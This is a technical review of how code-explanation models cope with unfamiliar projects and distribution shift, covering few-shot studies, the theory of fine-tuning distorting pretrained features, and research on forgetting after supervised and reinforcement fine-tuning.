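In a private application built on Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, the calls to Django are familiar from pretraining, but the company's own rules, such as how it calculates a discount, are new. The input shift therefore varies from function to function, and a model might explain the login page well and the discount badly. Compared with the fine-tuning set, both the project and the organisation are different, and Django code may be much more common. There is also a convention shift if the company's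 explanations cite business policies or follow a fixed template. Whether code is private is a poor guide to how much of it resembles public code.

Changing every name in a famous project shifts the token frequencies relative to pretraining but leaves the program's structure and behaviour unchanged. The right explanations also stay the same apart from the names, so this is close to a pure covariate shift. The model may still have learned the original project, and could recognise it by its structure. Relative to the fine-tuning set, the project itself is also new, unless that set included the original.

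Changing names can also remove information. Diera and colleagues used a test set with function names replaced by `func` and variable names by numbered arguments, which would make the code harder for a person to explain too. A drop in score could then reflect missing clues rather than unfamiliarity. Replacing names with equally informative ones would avoid this.

If a public project began after a model's pretraining ended, the pretraining data can't include it. The time shift relative to pretraining may still be slight, because the project may copy older code or use old libraries in the usual way. A language model may also have written part of it, since most professional programmers now use coding agents. Relative to a fine-tuning set from before the project began, both time and project have shifted. A newer fine-tuning set could contain the project, making it in-distribution for fine-tuning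 but still absent from pretraining.

Material is new only relative to a particular version of a model. *LUNA* (2023) describes how researchers used material published after a model's training cutoff as out-of-distribution data, and warns that such benchmarks may soon go out of date as models evolve.

Code in an in-house language with no public examples has the largest input shift of the four, relative to both pretraining and the fine-tuning set. The language probably borrows features such as loops and conditions from public ones, but it may give a familiar symbol an unfamiliar meaning. This happens even between versions of Python, where `5 / 2` gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3, so the correct explanation of the same text depends on the version. Such a difference is a change in *P(y | x)*, even if people still prefer the same kinds of explanation. Putting the language's manual in the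 prompt could resolve it, much as naming the product resolves "it doesn't run". If the company fine-tunes a model on its own explained code, the language becomes in-distribution relative to that set but remains far from the pretraining data.

### When the training data are secret

All four cases depend on guesses about pretraining, and some researchers doubt that "out-of-distribution" means much for large language models. The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) notes that training collections are so large that it is hard to define what a model has not seen. *AP-OOD* (2026) adds that the data are often proprietary and that models go through several phases of training, so it is unclear which data count as in-distribution. Hupkes and colleagues use "assumed shift" for studies that assume, without checking, that their training and test data differ.

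Ghosh, Das and colleagues argue in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is unclear even in ordinary public datasets. In a test of reasoning about sentence pairs, they treated a change of genre as out-of-distribution and found no substantial difference in the results. They prefer artificial languages defined by explicit grammars, in which they can change one rule at a time and calculate exactly how far the new language is from the old. However, these languages consist of strings of digits, which, unlike code, have no purpose or audience for a model to explain.

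One reply to the objection is that exposure is a matter of degree. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model on stories that should contain no typing errors, then increased the shift gradually by adding errors to a chosen percentage of the words in the test stories. For larger models, *OODBench* (2026) estimated how much its unusual images overlapped with the training data of open models that process images and text. It reports with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of such models. Neither study concerns code, but similar comparisons are possible for code models with public training data.

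The objection is strongest against claims about the pretraining of closed models, because outsiders have only indirect evidence about it, such as a cutoff date. It has little force against claims about fine-tuning data or few-shot examples, which the evaluator usually chose. Arakelyan and colleagues could not rule out that Codex, an OpenAI code model with undisclosed training data, had seen their test functions. But Codex did better with examples from the same project or organisation than with random ones, and that difference is evidence about the effect of the examples whatever Codex had seen before.

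Low exposure to a codebase doesn't determine how well a model will explain it, because the model may be unfamiliar with some aspects of the code or its conventions and familiar with others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goal changes. For example, a model could know a public code library thoroughly and still write the wrong kind of explanation for the team that maintains it.

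## How code models fare on projects they were not trained on

Code models usually score lower on projects that were absent from their training data, but a few examples from the new project often recover much of the loss. Arakelyan and colleagues measured this recovery in 2023 on JavaScript functions and their docstrings, the descriptions programmers attach to them. They gave each model up to eight worked examples, taken either from the same folder as the test functions or at random from elsewhere. They fine-tuned CodeT5 on the examples and included them in the prompt for Codex and ChatGPT. The BLEU scores below are out of 100.

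| Model | No examples | Random examples | Examples from the same folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | – | 3.58 | 14.39 |
| Codex | 1.55 | 7.17 | 20.34 |
| ChatGPT | 5.74 | 5.47 | 7.47 |

Giving CodeT5 more examples did not close the gap. With 32 examples, it scored 18.31 when they came from the same folder and 5.02 when they were random. Grouping the functions by project or organisation instead of folder gave similar results. The team could only use ten folders, fifteen projects and eight organisations, because each group needed at least 96 documented functions, and a young project would often have far fewer.

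Codex scored lowest with zero-shot prompting, the opposite of what Bhattacharya and colleagues concluded in the same year. Even random examples raised its score by more than five points. Random examples lowered ChatGPT's score slightly in the comparison by folder but raised it in those by project (from 5.48 to 6.58) and organisation (from 4.63 to 6.48). ChatGPT also refused to answer some vague or noisy prompts, and each refusal scored zero, which probably hid part of the benefit of good examples.

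Codex's low zero-shot score may have had little to do with unfamiliar code. In *Few-shot training LLMs for project-specific code-summarization*, Ahmed and Devanbu (2022) tested another version of Codex, which averaged only 2.96 without examples, 6.22 with one, and 21.22 with ten. They point out that OpenAI trained Codex on GitHub files, where a description usually comes before the code. The model therefore had little practice at writing a description after the code.

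Chat models have since been trained extensively to follow instructions, so this handicap should affect them much less. The Codex results show that zero-shot prompting does not always perform best when training and test data differ, but they are a poor guide to how well a current model would do without examples.

### Docstring style or knowledge of the code

Examples from the same project can help a model because they show how the team writes its docstrings and contain names, libraries and concepts that the test functions may also use.

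Arakelyan and colleagues also tested the reverse task, generating code from a docstring, where examples of docstring style should help little. Codex's score still rose from 16.82 with random examples to 25.73 with examples from the same folder on CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also compares program structure. This suggests that the same-folder examples gave Codex more than docstring style. CodeT5 scored 15.23 with random examples and 14.67 with examples from the same folder, so its large gain in summarisation may have come mostly from docstring style.

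There are other ways to read both results. Arakelyan and colleagues suggest that writing code was harder for the models, which made the effect of the shift less noticeable. CodeT5 also improved slightly on chrF, a metric that compares runs of characters, scoring 19.36 with examples from the same folder and 17.61 with random ones. Codex may have copied a team's naming habits without learning much about what its software does.

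Another experiment suggests that having examples similar to the function being explained matters more than taking them from the same project. For each test function, the team retrieved the eight most similar functions from the training data, which contained none of the test projects. With these as examples, Codex scored about 21.5 in the comparison by project, versus 19.00 with examples from the project itself. The team then pooled the retrieved functions for each project and drew eight from the pool, without matching them to the function being explained. The score fell to 12.96, still well above the 6.84 for random examples.

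Some retrieved functions were near-copies of test functions, so a model could nearly match the reference docstring by imitating the example. Retrieval also worked less well when the test functions came from a different dataset, The Vault, even though both datasets draw on GitHub. The Vault's docstrings were longer and usually described each parameter. Arakelyan and colleagues removed these differences as well as they could, but believe subtle ones remained.

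Ahmed and Devanbu found a much smaller benefit from using the same project. They took eight Java and Python projects and replaced ten examples from other projects with ten from the project itself, all older than the function to be summarised. Codex's average BLEU rose from 21.74 to 24.37. An Android library called geopackage-android accounted for 59% of the total gain; its score rose from 26.97 to 39.46. The other seven projects gained 1.2 points on average. Ahmed and Devanbu cite research suggesting that people tend to notice improvements of more than two points, and only three of the eight projects improved that much.

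The two studies differ most in how well Codex did with examples from other projects. On JavaScript, Codex scored 18.42 with ten random examples in Ahmed and Devanbu's study, but only about 7 with up to eight in Arakelyan and colleagues' study. Both studies took their functions from versions of CodeSearchNet, but they used different versions of Codex and different prompts. Ahmed and Devanbu also marked where each example's description ended and discarded anything Codex wrote after that marker. These differences may explain much of the 13-point gap that Arakelyan and colleagues found between random examples and examples from the same folder. If so, a stronger model with a better prompt gains less from project-specific examples.

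### New projects and newer code

Prompting experiments don't show what a model saw during its original training. *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization* avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on three sets of 50,879 Java methods each. The first set mixed methods from all the projects, the second left out the test projects entirely, and the third included the test projects but only methods from before 2019. The study then compared pairs of models on the same test methods.

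The best model, a Transformer with 68 million weights, scored 58.1 BLEU when its training data included other methods from the test projects and 14.1 when it did not. The age of the training code made much less difference. On methods from 2020, the Transformer scored 65.6 after mixed training and 56.3 after training on code from before 2019. On another test set, the model trained on older code from the same projects scored 56.1, and the model trained on code of all ages from other projects scored 14.3.

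Much of the advantage probably came from repeated comments. In the shared test sets, 56.3% of the comments also appeared word for word in the training data, paired with different code or another version of the same code. After mixed training, the Transformer reproduced 41.1% of the reference comments exactly, compared with 1.7% when the test projects were new to it. Removing the repeated comments lowered scores but did not change the main findings. The team concluded that such models are better at following their training examples than at writing new summaries.

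The split also changed which model won. The team compared Code2Vec and Code2Seq on a related task, choosing a name for a method, and scored them by F1, which measures how well the chosen name overlaps with the real one. Code2Vec scored 57.9 and Code2Seq 46.5 with mixed training, but on new projects Code2Vec fell to 16.7 and Code2Seq to 33.0. Code2Vec can only pick a name that occurs in its training data, whereas Code2Seq builds names from fragments of words. A company that chose between them using a shuffled test set would have picked the worse model for a new project.

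The right split depends on how the model will be used. Training on older code from the same projects closely resembles the situation of a team that already has thousands of documented methods and wants help with the next one. The test on new projects, where scores were about a quarter as high, is a better match for a team with no documentation.

The 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, which covered five models, seven tasks and five kinds of shift, also found that time mattered little, at least for classifying programs. Its classification tests came from Hu and colleagues' CodeS collection. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in either direction when the programs were by new authors or from a later period.

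Unfamiliar syntax had a much less predictable effect. It cut accuracy by 12.62 to 15.69 percentage points on one Python dataset, depending on the model, but raised it by 1.23 to 2.06 points on another. The kind of shift alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much performance will drop.

The damage is also hard to spot in advance, because the team's detectors for the classification tasks did little better than guessing when the syntax changed. Detection worked better in code search, where a model ranks pieces of code by how well they match a description. When the researchers altered the names and other tokens in the code, a detector that used the score of the best match had an AUROC of 87.28%, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen altered program as more unusual than a randomly chosen original one.

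The study's seven tasks did not include code explanation. The closest is probably code search, which also depends on connecting code with a description. Altering the tokens of Python code lowered the models' search scores by 30 to 41 points out of 100, while altering the syntax lowered them by about one point. Shi and colleagues suggest that search relies on words shared by the description and the code. Explanations may depend on names in a similar way, but we can't tell from this study whether that is true of current systems, because its five models date from 2019 to 2021 and don't include large models of the kind behind today's chat assistants.

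### Unfamiliar names and libraries

Names can mislead a model that has learned to rely on them. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, fine-tuned CodeBERT to detect security flaws in code from 700 projects. It correctly classified 81.66% of held-out samples from those projects but only 64.01% of samples from 200 other projects. Half of the samples had no flaw, so guessing would have scored about 50%. In a second task, inferring a variable's type, accuracy fell from 62.88% to 51.20%.

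The team then estimated how much each word in a sample contributed to CodeBERT's prediction. For 48.1% of the samples in the security task, the three most influential words were all names made up by developers. One sample reserved memory with the standard function `malloc` and never released it. CodeBERT gave almost all the weight to invented names and ignored `malloc`, the word that would have led a programmer to the flaw. Such names may be associated with flawed code in one project but have a different meaning, or not appear at all, in another.

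Changing the training method helped only slightly. The team tried several ways to make CodeBERT rely less on names, including its own method, which grouped samples with similar logic. On new projects, the best result for variable types was 54.00%, which recovered less than three of the nearly twelve points lost. The best result for security flaws was 64.72%, a gain of less than one point.

Relying on names to explain code is often reasonable, because a good name describes what a function does. But names can mislead when they are vague, out of date or peculiar to one company. *Context Matters* cites earlier work that found large language models also rely heavily on function names, and less on the structure of the code, when they write summaries. If a company calls its discount calculation `apply_blue`, a model that relies on the name will explain it badly, even if the arithmetic is simple.

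A new project may also use libraries that were missing from a model's training data. This is hard to check for a commercial model, so Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained their own in *On the Usage of Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They took a collection of Java code, removed every method that used any of about fifty chosen interfaces (sets of functions that a library offers to other programs), and pretrained a model with 110 million weights on the remaining nine million or so methods.

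The model had to predict the next library call from the preceding code. Without fine-tuning, it was right 72.88% of the time on familiar interfaces and 40.82% of the time on unseen ones. Accuracy varied a good deal by subject. It was 53.72% for security libraries but 23.78% for Android, whose calls are probably more specialised.

This is unusually clean evidence about unfamiliar code, since the team controlled all the pretraining data. However, it probably overstates how much models struggle to explain such code. To predict a call, a model has to produce the function's name, whereas a model explaining finished code can read the name and often guess what it means. The guess will fail mainly when a function does something its name doesn't suggest.

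Fine-tuning on the new interfaces helped, but later training undid most of the gain. The team trained the model on five groups of libraries, one after another. Its accuracy on the first group rose from 49.91% to 57.37% after training on that group, then fell to 51.73% after training on the fifth. Keeping all the earlier examples in the training data prevented this loss but left the model worse at learning the last group.

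### Current general-purpose models

*Context Matters*, from November 2026, tested three fairly cheap general-purpose models that are closer to those programmers use now: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2. The test used 6,932 methods from 12 well-known Python projects. Each model wrote a docstring for each method five times, with different amounts of the surrounding code and with that code's own docstrings either kept or removed. The table shows BLEU scores out of 100, averaged over the three models.

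| Code in the prompt | Other docstrings removed | Other docstrings kept |
|---|---|---|
| The method alone | 6.1 | – |
| The class that contains it | 8.1 | 17.4 |
| The whole file | 9.3 | 16.6 |

Showing the models the rest of the class without its docstrings raised the score by two points, and including the docstrings added another nine. With docstrings included, showing the whole file did no better than showing the class, although the average prompt was about three times as long. The surrounding docstrings work rather like few-shot examples from the same project, since each one pairs a piece of the project's code with its description.

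As with the earlier models, the gain seems to come partly from style. Gemini's scores on BLEU and similar metrics improved the most, but a language model judging mostly on accuracy preferred the docstring Gemini wrote from the version with other docstrings in only 52.0% of the class-level comparisons. According to the study, Gemini picked up the project's way of writing docstrings, which brought its text closer to the references without making it much more informative. The judge favoured the version with other docstrings for all three models, but never by a wide margin.

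Including the file's other docstrings in the prompt sometimes did improve the content of the explanations. One test item was code from `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, that guesses a page's character encoding. With the docstrings, DeepSeek correctly explained that the library falls back on this guess when no encoding has been set. Without them, its explanation included speculation about web headers and memory use, and the judge marked it down for claims the code did not support.

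These results don't show how the models would handle unfamiliar code, because the models may have been trained on every test method, docstring included. The 12 projects are public, and all the test methods predate the models' training cutoffs, which range from October 2023 to March 2025. This matters less when comparing prompts, because the same methods appear in each. Even so, the neighbouring docstrings could help a model reproduce one it had memorised. The study argues against this for several reasons, including that the generated docstrings were typically about six times as long as the originals.

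None of these studies provides the most direct evidence, which would come from testing a current general-purpose model on explaining code written after its training cutoff. *Context Matters* leaves that to future work and suggests comparing methods added after March 2025 with older ones. If both sets came from the same 12 projects, the docstring style would stay roughly constant, so a lower score on the newer methods would more likely reflect the code itself than a change in style. But new methods in a famous project still resemble the rest of it, so a small drop would be weak evidence of how the model would perform on a private codebase.

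## Why fine-tuning can make a model worse outside its training data

In Weyssow and colleagues' experiment, later rounds of fine-tuning undid most of the gain from the first. Fine-tuning might also damage what a model learned in pretraining, including knowledge that would help with code outside the fine-tuning set. A zero-shot model would then do better on that code simply because it hasn't been fine-tuned.

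In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explained how fine-tuning can make a model worse on unfamiliar data and tested the explanation on image classifiers. They treat a model as two parts. The earlier layers turn an input into features, which are numbers that describe it, and the output layer combines the features into an answer. Full fine-tuning trains both parts, while linear probing trains only the output layer. With either method, the output layer usually starts with random or zero weights, because the pretrained model wasn't trained to sort images into the new task's categories.

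### How the features become distorted

The theory concerns a simple model whose prediction for an input *x* is *v*ᵀ*Bx*. The matrix *B* computes the features, and *v* is the output layer. Training reduces the squared error on pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) by moving the weights against the gradient, which for *B* is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i \left(v^\top B x_i - y_i\right) v\, x_i^\top$$

Every term in the sum ends with a training input. If a new input *u* is perpendicular to all the training inputs, each product *xᵢ*ᵀ*u* is zero, so training never changes its features *Bu*. Training does change the features of the training inputs, and Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion."

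The same output layer applies to every input. During fine-tuning, it adjusts to the changing features of the training inputs, so it ends up poorly matched to inputs whose features stayed the same.

We can calculate the size of the error in an example with two input numbers. Suppose the correct output is *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the model predicts *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂). Pretraining has found the ideal feature, (*b*₁, *b*₂) = (1, 1), and the output weight *v* starts at 0. All the training inputs have *x*₂ = 0, so we can use the single example (1, 0), whose correct output is 1.

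Linear probing raises *v* to 1 and recovers the truth for every input. Full fine-tuning changes *b*₁ as well. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at these rates:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2(vb_1 - 1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2(vb_1 - 1)\,v, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0$$

Multiplying the first rate by *v* gives the same result as multiplying the second by *b*₁, so *v*² − *b*₁² never changes. It starts at 0 − 1 = −1. Training ends when the prediction for (1, 0) is right, which means *vb*₁ = 1. Putting *b*₁ = 1/*v* into *v*² − *b*₁² = −1 gives

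$$v^4 + v^2 - 1 = 0$$

and therefore *v* ≈ 0.79 and *b*₁ ≈ 1.27.

| Method | *v* | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |

The correct answer is 1 in both columns. Full fine-tuning fits the training input perfectly but gets (0, 1) wrong, even though the pretrained feature was ideal for that input. Stopping early doesn't help, because the prediction at (0, 1) always equals *v*, which only climbs from 0 to 0.79.

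Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result. When the output layer starts far from its ideal value and the pretrained features are good enough, the error outside the training data stays above a fixed limit throughout fine-tuning. They therefore recommend linear probing before full fine-tuning. In the example, probing brings *v* to 1, which reduces the training error to zero, so full fine-tuning changes nothing.

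### Results on ten image shifts

The team fine-tuned image models on six datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. For example, they fine-tuned one model on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. They fine-tuned another on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe.

| Method | Average in-distribution accuracy | Average out-of-distribution accuracy |
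|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning scored about two points higher than linear probing on familiar data and about seven points lower on shifted data. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning scored higher on shifted data than linear probing alone. Three of the ten shifts account for most of the seven-point gap, including the shift from sketches to other kinds of picture, where full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and linear probing 79.7%. On the other seven shifts, full fine-tuning scored about one point lower on average.

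As the theory predicts, fine-tuning still trailed, by 61.3% to 67.1%, even when the team stopped training at the best point for the shifted data. They also measured how far the features moved in a model trained on some kinds of animal and tested on others. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but in the simple theory the features of inputs perpendicular to the training data don't move at all. In a deep network, all inputs pass through the same layers, so fine-tuning evidently distorts the features of shifted images too, only somewhat less.

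The theory applies when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, and Kumar and colleagues tested cases where one of these conditions fails. With a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning beat linear probing on the shifted animals, 71% to 66%, presumably because the features needed improving. Fine-tuning also won when the shift was small, scoring 92.3% to linear probing's 82.7% on a test set that closely resembled the training data.

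Linear probing still needs labelled examples, so these experiments don't compare fine-tuning with a zero-shot model.

### What CLIP lost in fine-tuning

CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained on images and captions from the web, can classify images without further training. It compares an image with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and picks the closest. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on five shifted versions of that dataset, which included sketches, sculptures and objects in unusual settings.

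A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the shifted versions too, so raw accuracy under shift partly reflects how good the model is in general. Effective robustness removes this part:

$$\rho(f) = \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)\right)$$

Here Acc_ref is the accuracy of model *f* on the reference data, in this case ImageNet. The function *β* gives the expected accuracy under shift for a model that has the same reference accuracy but was trained only on the reference data. Suppose models trained only on ImageNet typically score 50% on the shifted sets when they score 76% on ImageNet. A model that scores 76% on ImageNet and 73% under shift then has an effective robustness of 23 points.

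| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Output layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the zero-shot weights and those with all layers fine-tuned | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Zero-shot CLIP had high effective robustness. Wortsman and colleagues point to its large and varied pretraining data. The model was also not trained on ImageNet, so it had less chance to learn patterns that hold only there. A rival explanation is that its pretraining data may have covered sketches and sculptures well. Fine-tuning all the layers lowered accuracy under shift by nearly five points. Fine-tuning only the output layer lowered it by less than one point, but effective robustness still fell sharply, because a model with 85% accuracy on ImageNet is expected to do better under shift than one with 77%.

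Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning with the output layer that zero-shot CLIP builds from captions. That layer already worked well, so a randomly initialized output layer can't explain this loss.

A small change to the two-number example shows how fine-tuning can harm a model that starts out nearly right. Let *v*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ all start at 1, but let the truth be *y* = 1.2*x*₁ + *x*₂. The untrained model is right at (0, 1) and slightly wrong at (1, 0). Fine-tuning on (1, 0) keeps *v* and *b*₁ equal and raises both to about 1.10, so the prediction at (0, 1) also rises to about 1.10, when it should be 1. Linear probing would raise *v* to 1.2 and do more harm here, unlike in CLIP. But in both the example and CLIP, correcting the answers on one kind of input makes answers on another kind worse because the two kinds share weights.

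Wortsman and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by averaging each weight of the zero-shot model, *θ*₀, with the matching weight of the fine-tuned model, *θ*₁:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

With *α* = 0.5, the averaged model surprisingly beat both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on ImageNet and on average across the distribution shifts. Averaging two networks trained separately from random starting points usually produces one that does no better than guessing. Averaging probably works here because fine-tuning began from the zero-shot weights and stayed fairly close to them. In a simpler version with only the output layer fine-tuned, the two models tended to make different mistakes, and each was more confident on the kind of data it handled better.

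Fine-tuning settings also strongly affected accuracy under distribution shift, and ImageNet accuracy didn't reveal which settings were best. With a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates (the size of each training step) gave ImageNet scores only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points.

### Forgetting in language models

Wortsman and colleagues studied only images. Researchers who fine-tune language models more often measure forgetting, a drop in scores on tasks the model could already do. Forgetting differs from failing on unfamiliar code within one task, but both involve inputs missing from the fine-tuning data.

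The drop can be large. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from, their parents. Scores on general abilities were 33.2 points lower on average. Eight of the models specialised in programming, and these are their average scores:

| Test | Parent | Fine-tuned | Parent shown the fine-tuned model's answer |
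|---|---|---|---|
| Solving programming problems | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Following instructions | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Answering questions in a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Including exactly three comment lines in a program | 31.5 | 19.1 | 31.1 |

The last column shows the team's remedy. They put the fine-tuned model's answer into the parent model's prompt and had the parent write the final answer. This kept most of both models' strengths, but it requires running two models for every question.

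These models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers that someone else supplies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used both methods to train a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, supervised fine-tuning had caused more forgetting.

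They traced the difference to how far training moved the model's answers on the new task. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where *π*₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and *π* is the same for the trained model. The divergence is zero if training leaves the probabilities unchanged. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and for 96% in a small experiment with images.

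The image experiment resembles code explanation in that each question had several right answers. The model had to label a handwritten digit as even or odd, and any even digit was an acceptable label for an even one. Supervised training on an arbitrary choice of correct labels caused a lot of forgetting. But when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to what the model already preferred, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on code explanations similar to those the model would write itself may therefore cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on explanations in a very different style.

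In the same image experiment, changes in the model's internal features predicted forgetting less well, accounting for only 52% to 55% of the variation. This is evidence against the idea that forgetting depends simply on how much the features change. It is weaker evidence against feature distortion, which depends on features changing more for some inputs than for others.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, question the KL account. They identified the attention heads, small units that move information between tokens, that a 3-billion-weight model used to answer chemistry questions. After two passes through the data, reinforcement learning had preserved 72.5% of these heads and supervised fine-tuning 59.0%, although the model trained by reinforcement learning had the larger KL divergence. This may conflict less with the findings of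 Shenfeld and colleagues than it appears to, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured the divergence on older tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so they were comparing one stage of training with two.

The source of the training answers seems to matter more than the training algorithm. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on models with up to 8 billion weights. They concluded that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities because the model trains on its own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model still caused forgetting, but much less when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

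### How much depends on the settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from badly chosen settings. They repeated several earlier experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches (the sets of examples used in each training step). On a tool-use task, these settings lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on older ones. In one case from *Retaining by Doing*, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

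Gentle training settings didn't always prevent losses on older tasks. On questions from the American bar exam, the supervised fine-tuning setting with the best trade-off gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on older tasks. Another method gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4. It trains the model on its own answers, using a copy of the model that sees the correct answer as the teacher.

A lower learning rate can even look worse than a higher one. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a test of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning data for one pass. Its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher learning rate and to 40.5% at a rate one-fifth as high. Its programming score rose from 37.5% to 42.2% at the higher rate but fell to 34.4% at the lower one. A second pass at the lower rate brought programming back up to 38.2%, so stopping training too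 soon may have been part of the problem.

The amount of pretraining may matter too. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes earlier findings that longer pretraining increases forgetting and that low learning rates partly reduce this forgetting. The effect of longer pretraining fits Kumar and colleagues' theory that fine-tuning does the most harm when the pretrained features are good, though it may have a different cause.

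An evaluator can't tell from a good score on the fine-tuning task which settings were safe. Joshi and colleagues also looked for warning signs during training, such as how far the weights had moved, but none separated the harmful runs from the harmless ones. They had to test the older abilities directly, although three well-chosen tests were enough to pick the same settings as all nine for every task they tried.

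### Lost features or new habits

A fine-tuned model may do worse because its features have changed or because it has learned to answer in a certain way. One of the models that Tang, Hua and colleagues tested estimated the nutritional content of meals. When someone wrote "Hello, world!", it replied with an amount of carbohydrate. It may still have been able to recognise a greeting, but its training had rewarded only one form of answer.

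The closest counterpart to feature distortion for language models comes from Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*. They start from the hypothesis that a model stores far more features than it has dimensions, as directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. If *h* is the model's internal state and feature *i* has direction *fᵢ* and strength *aᵢ*, reading off that feature gives

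$$f_i^\top h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\, f_i^\top f_j$$

The reading of one feature includes interference from other active features. This interference stays small as long as the features' directions are almost perpendicular or few features are active at once. Training on data from a narrow domain repeatedly activates the same group of features and pushes their directions together. For example, if two directions come to overlap by 0.3, a feature with strength 2 adds 0.6 to the reading of the other. On other tasks, this extra interference can make the model predict the wrong next word.

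Chen, Zhu and Wang designed a training method to limit this interference and report that it outperformed existing remedies across three model families and 14 tasks. This supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because a method that keeps a model close to its starting point could reduce forgetting for other reasons.

Joshi and colleagues found that most of the forgetting after fine-tuning appeared in tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a solution to a mathematics problem. Multiple-choice scores fell much less. The models may have kept the knowledge but lost some of the ability to express it in the required form. But the two kinds of test also covered different subjects, which could explain the gap, so they suggest testing the same abilities in both formats.

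Learning a style can also make a model's answers wrong, even when its features don't change. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin et al., 2026) proves this for a simple model with fixed features and two possible answers, each of which can be worded in several ways. For instance, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct replies to 2 + 2, but a teacher may always use one of them. Supervised training on only correct replies can still produce wrong answers when the teacher favours one wording more strongly for one answer than for the other. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness avoids this problem in this model.

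Suppose a fine-tuning set always describes functions that can fail as "Raises an error", but describes functions that can't fail in ten different ways. The fine-tuned model then puts all its probability for "can fail" on one phrase and splits its probability for "can't fail" across ten. If it picks the single most likely phrase, it may write "Raises an error" for some functions that can't fail. This result depends on the simple model's assumptions, including that inputs are off-centre in a particular sense, and nobody has shown how large the effect is in real explanations.

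### Applying the theory to code explanation

None of these studies measured code explanation, and the theory of feature distortion only partly applies to it. A language model fine-tuned to explain code doesn't need a new output layer. It produces each token with the layer it used in pretraining, so it starts much closer to a good solution than *v* = 0 in the first example. The theory fits classifiers better, such as the CodeBERT model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned to detect security flaws, because that task needed new outputs. CLIP shows that a good starting point doesn't rule out damage, but starting there removes the condition that, in the theory, makes damage hardest to avoid.

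Low-rank adapters may limit the damage further. Kumar and colleagues cite several studies in which methods that train only a small part of a model did better under distribution shift. But an adapter can still change the features, because a few trained weights can have a large effect. Joshi and colleagues leave low-rank fine-tuning as an open question. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' 2023 study, the only fine-tuned model used an adapter, and its scores improved.

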